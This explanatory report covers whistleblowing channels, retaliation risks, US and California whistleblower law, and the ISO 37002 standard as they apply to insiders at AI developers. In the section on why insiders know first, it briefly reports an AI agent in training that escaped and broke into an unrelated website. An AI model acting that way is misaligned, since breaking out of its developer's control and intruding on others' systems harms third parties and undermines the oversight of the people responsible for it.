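# Whistleblowing systems and legal protection for people who report AI safety concerns

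## What whistleblowing is and why AI companies depend on it

Whistleblowing is when a present or former member of an organisation discloses practices that are "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate" and under the employer's control, to someone who may be able to act on them. This is the most often used definition, and it comes from *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review from Canada's public-sector integrity office, quotes it in full.

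That wording covers more than crime, which matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because risky conduct there often breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. When the report was written, such a release could endanger people without violating any statute. Later laws have narrowed that gap but not closed it.

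Ordinary disagreement at work involves no wrongdoing. Engineers at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may argue for weeks over whether a model needs more testing. The engineer who loses the argument has nothing to blow the whistle on unless the decision broke a law or a safety commitment, or put people in danger. For safety researchers and "red-teamers" (people who attack a model to find its flaws), whistleblowing is harder to tell apart from ordinary work, because raising dangers is their job. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* uses a narrower definition that requires contacting someone the reporter is not authorised to contact, so a red-teamer who files a worrying result with a manager would not qualify. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from a non-profit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for stronger laws, Ganz and Koch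 (2026) warn that employers can deny safety researchers and red-teamers legal protection by arguing that they were only doing their work.

A leak is any unauthorised release of inside information. Someone who tells a reporter a launch date is leaking but not exposing wrongdoing. A leak can also be whistleblowing, as when someone hands over secret documents that show misconduct. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) argues that even disclosing state secrets can be justifiable if the discloser keeps within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know.

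Resigning in protest also differs from whistleblowing. A person who quits withdraws their own labour, which is close to conscientious objection, and *Charting Dissent*, a book chapter on political whistleblowing, distinguishes conscientious objection from whistleblowing. An engineer who resigns with a statement that the company moves too fast has not reported a specific wrong. If the same engineer later tells a regulator about a suppressed test result, that is whistleblowing even though they have left, because the definition includes former members.

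### Routes and degrees of openness

Whistleblowers can disclose a concern internally to their employer, externally to an authority such as a regulator, or publicly to the press or the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage saying that Microsoft employees can raise concerns about the company's AI safety framework through its existing internal channels, with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. The European Union's AI Office runs an external channel that Ganz and Koch describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts an early public disclosure from the data industry, in which Christopher Wylie, formerly of Cambridge Analytica, revealed that the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Wylie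 risked liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and federal inquiries followed.

Most people start inside. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* puts it at the great majority, and adds that when organisations punish internal reports, bad practices typically get worse until someone goes to the press or a government agency. The public route raises the most ethical questions, as Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes, and proposals to protect it usually attach conditions. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would have American law protect a public disclosure in any of these cases:

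- an earlier report, internal or external, brought no adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the reporter reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious;
- the reporter reasonably believes that the official routes would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Whichever route they take, people also choose whether to reveal their identity, and to whom. In an open report, everyone can see the reporter's name, as when a researcher emails the whole safety team to say that someone skipped a required test. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the name but keeps it from others. For example, an engineer might take training records to a lawyer, who has a professional duty of secrecy. In an anonymous report, even the recipient doesn't know the name. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, offers something close to this through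 Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without giving their names or revealing confidential information.

Anonymity protects people in a small technical team less than it seems to. If only five people saw a test result, a report that describes it narrows the possible reporters to those five. An anonymous channel also works better if messages can pass both ways, so that an investigator can ask the reporter questions such as what the log files meant.

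### Why insiders know first

Most of what outsiders learn about a frontier developer is what the developer chooses or is required to tell them. Bommasani and colleagues make this point about the whole industry, citing an index that scored major developers on their openness in 2024. On average, developers scored 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for the measures taken against them and 15 per cent for the effects of models once in use. These scores are two years old and are based on the developers' own reports.

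Test results are the clearest example of the problem. Before a release, a developer measures what a model can do and whether it behaves safely, then decides how much to publish. Some developers also give access to outside evaluators, independent organisations that test models or examine safety practices, but the developer decides how long that access lasts and how much it covers. Gitau and colleagues list what a person close to the tests might see but the public would not: results reported selectively, a test whose design predictably understates a model's abilities, results misrepresented to a regulator, or a release that went ahead although testing had indicated substantial risks. Katyal gives the precedent of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to perform differently in emissions tests than on the road. Outsiders could not inspect the software because it was proprietary.

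Unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to examine, since no customer or academic can try them, and incidents during training may leave no trace outside the company. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was still training escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an unrelated website. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of a Guardian article, mentions the incident. If the agent had got no further than OpenAI's own network, only people at OpenAI could have noticed.

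The best-known figures on how much insiders' reports catch concern fraud. Katyal reports that employee tips led to the first detection in nearly 40 per cent of cases, against 16.5 per cent for internal audits and 13.4 per cent for management review. Ganz and Koch rely on the same numbers to call whistleblower protection extremely effective. The figures don't support so strong a claim, since Katyal took them from a 2017 newspaper article and they cover only detected frauds. AI safety also has fewer settled definitions and trained auditors than fraud does, which could make insiders more valuable but could also make their reports harder to judge.

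### What a worker stands to lose

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported a concern. Boot lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison as common forms. Dismissal is easy in the United States, where most frontier developers outside China have their headquarters, because most employees there work "at will". This means the employer may end the job at any time, for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A whistleblower therefore has to find a law that forbids the particular punishment.

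Dismissal costs employees of AI companies far more than their salary because much of their pay is in equity. This equity vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments, usually over several years, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part.

The firmest recent figures come from the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, gives total staff costs of £258m for an average of 110 people. According to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, salaries made up £87m and shares £168m, so equity was about 66 per cent of the two combined. These figures cover only one office, where IT之家 notes that pay is very uneven and the largest packages go to AI researchers. The office also employs sales and government-affairs staff, so the split between salary and shares may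 be quite different for a typical employee.

According to Ganz and Koch, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earn a median of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. These figures are self-reported and cover only engineers. At that median, the equity is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. If a grant vests evenly over four years and the company dismisses the engineer after one, the engineer loses three years' worth, or roughly $735,000 to $950,000 at the original valuation, and more if the shares have risen. Gitau and colleagues describe American case law on compensation for unvested equity as thin and contested, so a court might not compensate the engineer for this loss.

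Both sets of figures predate Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. *How Startup Equity Works* (GTMnow, 2026) estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, more than nine in ten, became millionaires on paper, though it warns that estimates vary. Before the listing, staff could sell shares only at set times, mostly in company-run sales called tender offers. Even so, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14bn by June 2026. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job, unlike a colleague who joined last year and has almost nothing vested. Even vested shares are not always safe, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed in 2024.

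Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Many work in the United States on H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on the employer's continued sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues point out that dismissal can uproot a family and wipe out years of progress towards permanent residence. They add that protection comes too late for these workers if it arrives only after an official investigation ends. A person who has had to leave the country will also find it harder to pursue a claim there.

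Damage to a whistleblower's reputation is harder to measure. Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who leaves one will often apply to another, where the interviewers may be former colleagues. A candidate rejected for having reported a previous employer will rarely be able to prove that this was the reason.

Contracts also make employees cautious about speaking up. A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing a company's non-public information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. Courts will not always enforce such clauses against a whistleblower. Gitau and colleagues argue that the clauses deter people anyway, because an employee who is unsure of their rights or fears a lawsuit may say nothing.

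### What the employer may fairly protect

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. In Katyal's summary of American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable precautions to guard. Training methods can easily meet that test, and a rival that learned them could skip much of the research. Katyal also shows that this secrecy needs limits, because outsiders cannot check whether something qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, so companies can claim the label for information that does not deserve it. Federal law grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but this does not help someone who wants to report a practice that is dangerous but legal.

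Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a more serious matter because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues call securing unreleased weights against theft, including theft by insiders, a clear priority, and mention access controls and insider-threat detection among the methods. These measures can conflict with whistleblowing, since software that monitors for employees copying weights may also record an employee copying a test report for a regulator. The conflict is limited, because a report of danger will seldom need to include the weights, and a company can restrict access to them without restricting whom its staff may talk to.

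A report may be wrong or spiteful, so the people it accuses should be able to respond before colleagues treat it as fact. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect reports regardless of the reporter's motive, because employers often attack that motive to defeat a valid claim. These positions are compatible if investigators judge the evidence rather than the reporter's character.

Mistaken alarms also do harm. A false claim that a model can help build a weapon could frighten the public, lower a listed company's share price and take up the time of the few officials able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if the criteria for reporting AI incidents are too broad, important reports can get lost among unimportant ones. This is a reason to hear reports internally first. Katyal notes that a company can then correct a misunderstanding without the financial and reputational damage of a public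 dispute.

The difficulty of proving AI risks weakens the case for requiring proof from people who report them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that the nature and timing of these risks may be extremely hard to determine in advance and that experts disagree about them. An employee may therefore be unable to show a "substantial and specific danger", the test in some American laws that protect reports of serious danger even where no law was broken. The usual compromise is to protect reporters who had a reasonable belief, even if it proves mistaken. A belief is reasonable if another person with similar expertise would share it in the same circumstances. For AI, much depends on who that other person is, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether the same test result shows a danger. A court would then have to decide whether the more worried researcher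 was being reasonable.

### Two kinds of protection

Workers can be protected by their company's own whistleblowing management system and by the law. The system consists of the policy, people, channels and procedures for receiving, assessing, addressing and closing reports. ISO 37002, an international standard from 2021, sets out what it should contain. A good system can stop a dangerous release within days, but the company runs it and may be investigating its own executives. The law prohibits punishing someone for a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the law's conditions. It binds the company whether or not the company agrees, but its protection usually comes after the harm and extends only to the people and subjects that a statute covers. The following account covers both in chronological order, starting with American laws written before anyone had AI companies in mind.

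## The American law that existed before AI: protection for reporting illegal acts

No general federal law protects private-sector employees in the United States who report wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries or subjects, state statutes, and rules that judges have developed case by case. Many of these protect only reports of illegal acts. The statutes also differ on who may report and whom they may tell, so an AI worker with a sound concern can lose all protection by taking it to the wrong person.

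### Federal employees, listed companies and investors

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, such as a government scientist who tests AI models. They may report a violation of any law, rule or regulation. They may also report something legal if they reasonably believe it shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommend this test as a model for AI workers. In general, federal employees may tell anyone, including a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its disclosure. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay. Gitau and colleagues point out that the danger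 test has three decades of case law behind it, but staff of private AI companies cannot use the act.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares. The current text appears in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*; OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the Labor Department agency that handles the complaints. Employees may report conduct that they reasonably believe to be:

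- mail, wire, bank or securities fraud;
- a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets;
- a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

They may tell a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department does not reach a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the worker can go to federal court and request a jury trial. A successful claim brings reinstatement, back pay with interest, and legal costs.

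Google, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, Anthropic are listed companies. Section 806 covers a safety concern raised by their staff only when it is also a concern about fraud or a breach of SEC rules. If a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, an engineer who knows that it skipped the test may reasonably believe that the company has deceived its shareholders. If the company ran the test and described it accurately, an engineer who merely thinks the test was too easy has nothing to report under this section.

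Some people at unlisted companies can also use section 806. In 2014 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that it protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. This could help an outside evaluator who tests a listed developer's models. However, Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) notes that the Court mentioned possible limits, including that a contractor's work must last "a significant period of time". Two weeks of testing before a release might not be enough. Gitau and colleagues add that evaluators often work under a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract, which further weakens their position.

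Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects, according to the SEC's whistleblower report for fiscal 2025. The act also forbids retaliation, and a worker who wins a retaliation case gets double back pay. Since the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* in 2018, this protection has applied only to people who report to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank does cover unlisted developers, because they also sell shares to investors and can defraud them.

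### California's broader law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and the Institute for Law & AI calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their employees. The section protects public and private employees who report anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local rule. According to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), they may report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Here too, the law does not protect reports to journalists.

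The section applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so a California developer cannot defeat a red-teamer's claim by arguing that it hired the red-teamer to find violations. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal act, and employees whose employer punishes them because it suspects they may report something.

A worker can be wrong about the law and still have protection. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes a man who accused his employer of breaking California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He had misread the act, which forbids unequal pay only on grounds of sex, race or ethnicity. A California appeals court held in December 2025 that a reasonable belief that the employer had broken the law was enough. This matters for AI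 workers because the statutes that govern their industry are new and few courts have interpreted them.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the court may make the employer pay the employee's lawyers. The employer also owes a penalty of up to $10,000, which since January 2024 has gone to the employee instead of the state. An engineer at a frontier developer can lose many times that amount in unvested shares, so the damages matter far more than the penalty.

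### How a worker proves retaliation

Suppose that an engineer works in California for a listed AI developer. On 1 March she emails her manager to say that the company's latest SEC filing describes a safety test that nobody ran. On 12 April the company dismisses her and calls it a reorganisation. Under both Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5, she must show that the first four of these points are more likely true than not, and the company must then prove the fifth:

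1. She made a protected report. She does not have to prove that the filing was false, only that she reasonably believed it was, and her manager is a permitted recipient under both laws.
2. The employer knew. Her email settles this. If she had used an anonymous hotline, she would need evidence that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected that the report was hers.
3. The employer took action against her. Dismissal plainly qualifies, and so would a demotion, a suspension or a threat.
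4. The report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part. She could point to the six-week gap, to a good performance review in February, or to colleagues in similar jobs whom the company kept.
5. The company would have dismissed her anyway. It must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than hers. A redundancy list from January with her name on it would help the company much more than a manager's memory of having planned to let her go.

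According to the law firm Littler, a California appeals court ruled in July 2025 that an employer that proves the fifth point also does not have to pay the worker's legal fees under section 1102.5.

Judges have not always applied these steps. Wallen Lawson, who managed a company's paint sales in California shops, complained that his boss had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for. The shops would then have to sell it at a discount, and the company could avoid buying it back. Some months later the company fired him for poor performance. A federal court rejected his claim because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court held that the lower court had used the wrong test. A worker in Lawson's position can meet the burden even if the employer also had legitimate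 reasons. A developer with genuine complaints about an engineer's work must therefore still prove that those complaints alone would have led to the dismissal.

California made the fourth step easier in 2024. Under Senate Bill 497, if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes that the report was a cause until the employer shows otherwise. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code rather than section 1102.5. Section 98.6 also covers whistleblowing, however, and the law firm LCW reads it as including "certain whistleblower activity" under section 1102.5. The engineer in the example could use the presumption because she lost her job 42 days after her report.

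An employer can rebut the presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) gives the example of an employee caught stealing the day after making a complaint, where proof of the theft rebuts the presumption. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that courts already consider timing and that 90 days can be too long to suggest a connection, for instance if the worker received a promotion in between. That objection has some force, but an employer can use a record of the promotion as evidence. A more practical weakness is that an employer can avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to retaliate.

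Federal courts disagree about how strong the causal link must be. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as independent. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling and held that a whistleblower need not prove such intent, only that the report contributed to the firing. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard, so the ruling may apply well beyond Sarbanes-Oxley.

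The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In February 2025 the same appeals court ruled against him again, holding that the report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. The ruling cost him the $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), his lawyers counted eight federal appeals courts that use the looser definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). Murray had sued in 2014, and eleven years later he would have needed to win a second trial to recover anything. Kruger quotes the looser definition from the federal appeals court that covers California, so under Sarbanes-Oxley an engineer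 in San Francisco faces an easier test than one in New York.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Even a worker with a strong claim may stay silent because of a confidentiality agreement. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce such an agreement. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the SEC often charges companies simply for requiring broad agreements that make no exception for reports to the SEC. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC, so a developer could allow those reports, forbid staff to speak to any other agency, and still comply.

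Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker cannot sign away the rights in section 806, and an advance agreement to arbitrate these disputes privately has no effect. California's section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report. SB 53, the state's later law for AI workers, uses the same words, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that they would cover an individual confidentiality agreement that did not come from a wider company policy. The same doubt applies to section 1102.5.

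Disclosing a trade secret without permission can lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people from both when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law. A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing if the filing is under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

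An engineer who suspects fraud can therefore show a lawyer the training logs that support the suspicion, but has no immunity for giving the same logs to a journalist. The immunity covers only trade-secret liability, so the employer might still sue for breach of contract.

Even with immunity from a lawsuit, the engineer could lose their job. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a developer could argue that it fired the engineer for handing over the logs, not for making the report. That argument would be weaker if the engineer described the missing test to a regulator without attaching the logs.

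### How claims and awards have fared

Early claims under Sarbanes-Oxley mostly failed. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the whistleblower section, that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of these workers were employed by private subsidiaries of listed companies. The original wording, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), covered listed companies and their contractors but did not mention subsidiaries. Congress added them in 2010. The figure includes weak claims, so it does not measure how often genuine whistleblowers lose. But the dismissals show that a gap in the list of covered employers can end a case before anyone examines the retaliation.

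Workers who complained to California's Labor Commissioner did even worse. The senator who introduced Senate Bill 497 told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the office had dismissed just over 90 per cent of retaliation claims, largely because workers had to prove the employer's motive without access to the employer's evidence. Those claims concerned all kinds of labour rights, such as unpaid wages, and predate the 90-day presumption, so they are a poor guide to how an AI engineer with a good lawyer would fare in court today.

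The SEC's award programme paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers from 2011 to fiscal 2024, or about $5 million each, according to the National Law Review. A few very large awards raise that average. In fiscal 2024, two people shared about $98 million of the $255 million that the SEC awarded. The annual total fell to just over $60 million in fiscal 2025, for 48 people. Awards then more than doubled in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

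That recovery may not last. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money they brought in fell to about $1.1 billion. Each award is a percentage of the sanctions collected, so fewer and smaller sanctions will mean less money for whistleblowers later.

It is harder to tell whether awards attract useful reports or weak ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, up from about 24,980 the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm. That is more than 560 tips for each person who received an award that year. This ratio overstates how many tips are weak, because awards usually come years after the tip and a good tip earns no award if the sanctions stay below $1 million.

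Campaigners quoted by Whistleblower Network News warn that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps denying awards. Tips rose in the year that awards fell by three-quarters, which is some evidence against this, but potential whistleblowers could not have known the year's total until it was over. A proper test would compare the quality of tips before and after a change in the size of awards. The question matters less for AI safety, because a dangerous release that breaks no securities law leads to no SEC sanctions and therefore no award.

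### Dangers that break no law

The Institute for Law & AI gives an example that none of the main private-sector laws covers. A company's tests show that its model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon if the user makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester warns the government. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing the tester. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank do not protect the tester either if the company told its investors the truth. SB 53 and a federal bill, both written for AI workers, address this gap, and a 1998 British act protects reports of danger to health and safety.

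Several older American laws protect people who report dangers that break no law, but most are a poor fit for AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers in general to retaliate against employees who complain about safety at work. It would help a technician who reports an unsafe robot arm in a company laboratory, but the tester is worried about people outside the building. Federal rail law protects a worker who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, whether or not anyone broke a rule, but only in the rail industry. An Illinois statute comes closest to what the tester needs. It protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", but few people who train frontier models work there.

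The law on federal contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712, could matter much more. It protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants, and of their subcontractors, and it includes the "substantial and specific danger" test. A developer that sells its models to a federal agency is a contractor, so thousands of AI workers may qualify. Under the statute, a violation of law must relate to a federal contract, but it is unclear whether a danger must too. If a tester reported a danger in a consumer product, the employer would argue that the product was unrelated to any contract, and a judge might agree. The statute protects reports to Congress, an inspector general or a company official responsible for investigations, but not to the press.

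The danger test can be hard to meet in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests broadening the test for a government-run AI project, so that it protects anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Even where no statute applies, court-made law in many states bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and protecting public safety can qualify as such a policy. The Institute for Law & AI cautions that whistleblowers often cannot predict whether a court will apply this rule to their case, even with a lawyer's help. A worker who has already been fired may win compensation under the rule, but it offers little reassurance to a tester who is still deciding whether to report a concern.

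## ISO 37002: what the 2021 standard asks of an organisation

A company can choose to hear reports about dangers that break no law, and to protect the people who make them, before a statute requires it. ISO 37002 is the international guide to doing so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published it in July 2021. The tester who warns about a dangerous but legal release would count as a whistleblower under its definitions. But the standard is voluntary, so an employer that fires the tester anyway does not break the law just by departing from it.

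### Guidelines rather than requirements

ISO/TC 309, the ISO committee on the governance of organisations, prepared the standard. Several countries already had their own whistleblowing guidelines. Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led the working group, explains in EQS's *ISO 37002 whistleblowing standard* that these did not necessarily contradict one another, but each had blind spots. Casanovas Ysla (2022), in *Guía práctica para la gestión de la denuncia de irregularidades*, lists a British specification among the group's starting material. Casanovas Ysla, who also helped draft the standard, adds that ISO standards avoid legal terms so that people don't interpret them through a single country's legal tradition.

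ISO 37002 uses "should" where a stricter standard would use "shall". PECB's *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems* classes it as a "Type B" standard, which offers guidance and does not lead to certification. Companies can obtain certificates for ISO 37001, on preventing bribery, ISO 37301, on compliance in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. The bribery and compliance standards each contain a short clause on raising concerns, but neither goes into how to handle reports, so a company can use ISO 37002 for that. Casanovas Ysla cautions that a company does not have to follow ISO 37002 to obtain the bribery or compliance certificate, since that would turn guidance into a requirement. ISO (2025) has since issued a second edition of ISO 37001, which still sets requirements.

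A company that advertises itself as "ISO 37002 certified" has, at most, a favourable opinion from a firm it paid. Speeki, which sells such assessments, acknowledges that the result is not a certificate. Vandekerckhove notes that a national regulator could still make parts of the standard mandatory.

The 2021 text remains current. ISO reviews its management standards at least every five years, according to Casanovas Ysla. Serbia's national standards body lists ISO 37002 at ISO stage 90.93, "Standard confirmed", from 30 July 2026.

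ISO sells the full document and gives away only the definitions and clause headings. Much of the public commentary on the rest comes from firms that sell hotlines, training or assessments, and some of them make the wording sound stricter than it is. Speeki's account is among the most detailed, but it often says the standard "requires" what it only recommends.

### Trust, impartiality and protection

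Trust is one of three principles that apply to every part of the system. It means that people believe the organisation will take a report seriously, keep it confidential and protect whoever made it. Speeki argues that a hotline whose users never hear back destroys trust faster than having no hotline at all. It offers no data for this, but it is plausible that someone who reported once and heard nothing would not report again.

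Impartiality means the people who handle a case favour neither the reporter nor the accused, and do not let the organisation's commercial interests decide the outcome. Protection starts when the organisation receives the report, without waiting for the reporter to complain of harm. It also covers witnesses and the people accused.

Protecting a reporter's identity can be unfair to the person they report. A manager accused of hiding a test result needs the details to respond, but in a small team those details may reveal who reported it. ISO 37002 has separate clauses on protecting the reporter and protecting the accused, and whoever runs the case has to balance the two.

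### What the definitions cover

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) defines wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". Examples include breaking the law, breaching the organisation's own policies, gross negligence, and conduct that puts public health and safety, human rights or the environment at risk. The harm may be past, present or future. So if a company skips a test required by its own safety policy, an employee can report that as wrongdoing before any harm has occurred, even if no law required the test.

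ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2020), the draft that national bodies voted on in the summer of 2020, also listed "unethical behavior", which the final version omits. The omission probably makes little difference, because the list is open-ended and the definition already depended on harm.

This definition is so broad that almost any business decision could fall under it, since almost any can harm somebody. The definition alone therefore cannot separate wrongdoing from a decision that one engineer considers too risky, and each organisation has to draw that line in its own policy. The International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, ICC (2022), advise companies to decide in advance which kinds of report should go to a central channel and which should go elsewhere. A company could abuse this freedom by adopting a policy that covers only fraud and harassment, then presenting its system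 as modelled on ISO 37002.

ISO 37002 defines a whistleblower as anyone who reports suspected or actual wrongdoing and reasonably believes, at the time, that the information is true. The person need not be an employee. ISO's examples include contractors, consultants, suppliers, customers, investors and union representatives, as well as people who have held, or may in future hold, one of these positions. An outside evaluator who tests a company's product under an unpaid partnership would qualify, although they might have no claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

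"Detrimental conduct" is ISO's wider term for retaliation. It means any act or omission, even a threatened one, that relates to whistleblowing and can harm the reporter or someone connected with them. Examples include dismissal, poor performance ratings, blacklisting, legal action, isolation and revealing the reporter's identity. People who never reported anything can suffer it too, including relatives, colleagues who helped, and employees the company wrongly suspects of reporting.

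An organisation fails to take reasonable care if an investigator forwards a report without removing the reporter's name, or if managers know that colleagues are shunning the reporter and do nothing. Under the standard's definition, that failure is itself detrimental conduct, even if nobody intended harm. American statutes focus on what an employer did to a worker, so a company can follow them and still fall short of the standard.

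ISO 37002's definition of detrimental conduct excludes discipline for the reporter's own misconduct or poor performance if it is unrelated to the report. The definition sets no burden of proof for cases where an employer had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one, the problem American courts faced in *Lawson* and *Murray*. A company that wants to apply the definition fairly therefore needs its own rule. For example, it could require someone outside the reporter's management chain to approve any dismissal or demotion in the year after a report.

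### Setting up the system: clauses 4 to 7

The recommendations start at clause 4, which deals with scope. The organisation considers its circumstances, identifies who has an interest in the system and decides what the system will cover. Speeki's *Understanding the ISO Whistleblowing Guidelines in five simple steps* suggests asking whether the system covers every subsidiary and which countries' laws apply to it. ISO allows an organisation to apply the system to only part of a larger group, so a worker at an excluded subsidiary would be in much the same position as the subsidiary employees who lost their early Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

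Clause 5 divides responsibility between the governing body, which in a company is usually the board, and top management. In Speeki's summary, the board should:

- set objectives for the system and monitor whether management meets them;
- approve the whistleblowing policy;
- review information about how the system is working at planned intervals;
- make sure that it has enough resources;
- oversee how management runs and improves it.

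The board's role matters most when a report accuses a senior executive, because everyone below that executive has a reason to ignore it. Speeki says boards commonly leave the whole programme to the legal, compliance or human resources department, but it sells a remedy for this problem and publishes no figures on how often it occurs. Its *Whistleblowing programme* turns the board's duties into ten questions, including whether the minutes record the policy's approval and whether the budget is protected from cuts. It suggests that the programme is probably effective if top management can answer yes to all ten. This test is too lenient, because a board that relies on management's answers learns only what management believes or wants it to believe. Directors would learn more by speaking privately with the person who runs the system.

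Top management is responsible for making the system work from day to day. Under clause 5.2, it establishes a policy that commits the organisation to the three principles and to keeping reporters' identities confidential. PECB adds that executives should promote a "speak-up/listen-up" culture, for example by praising whistleblowers in meetings without revealing who they are.
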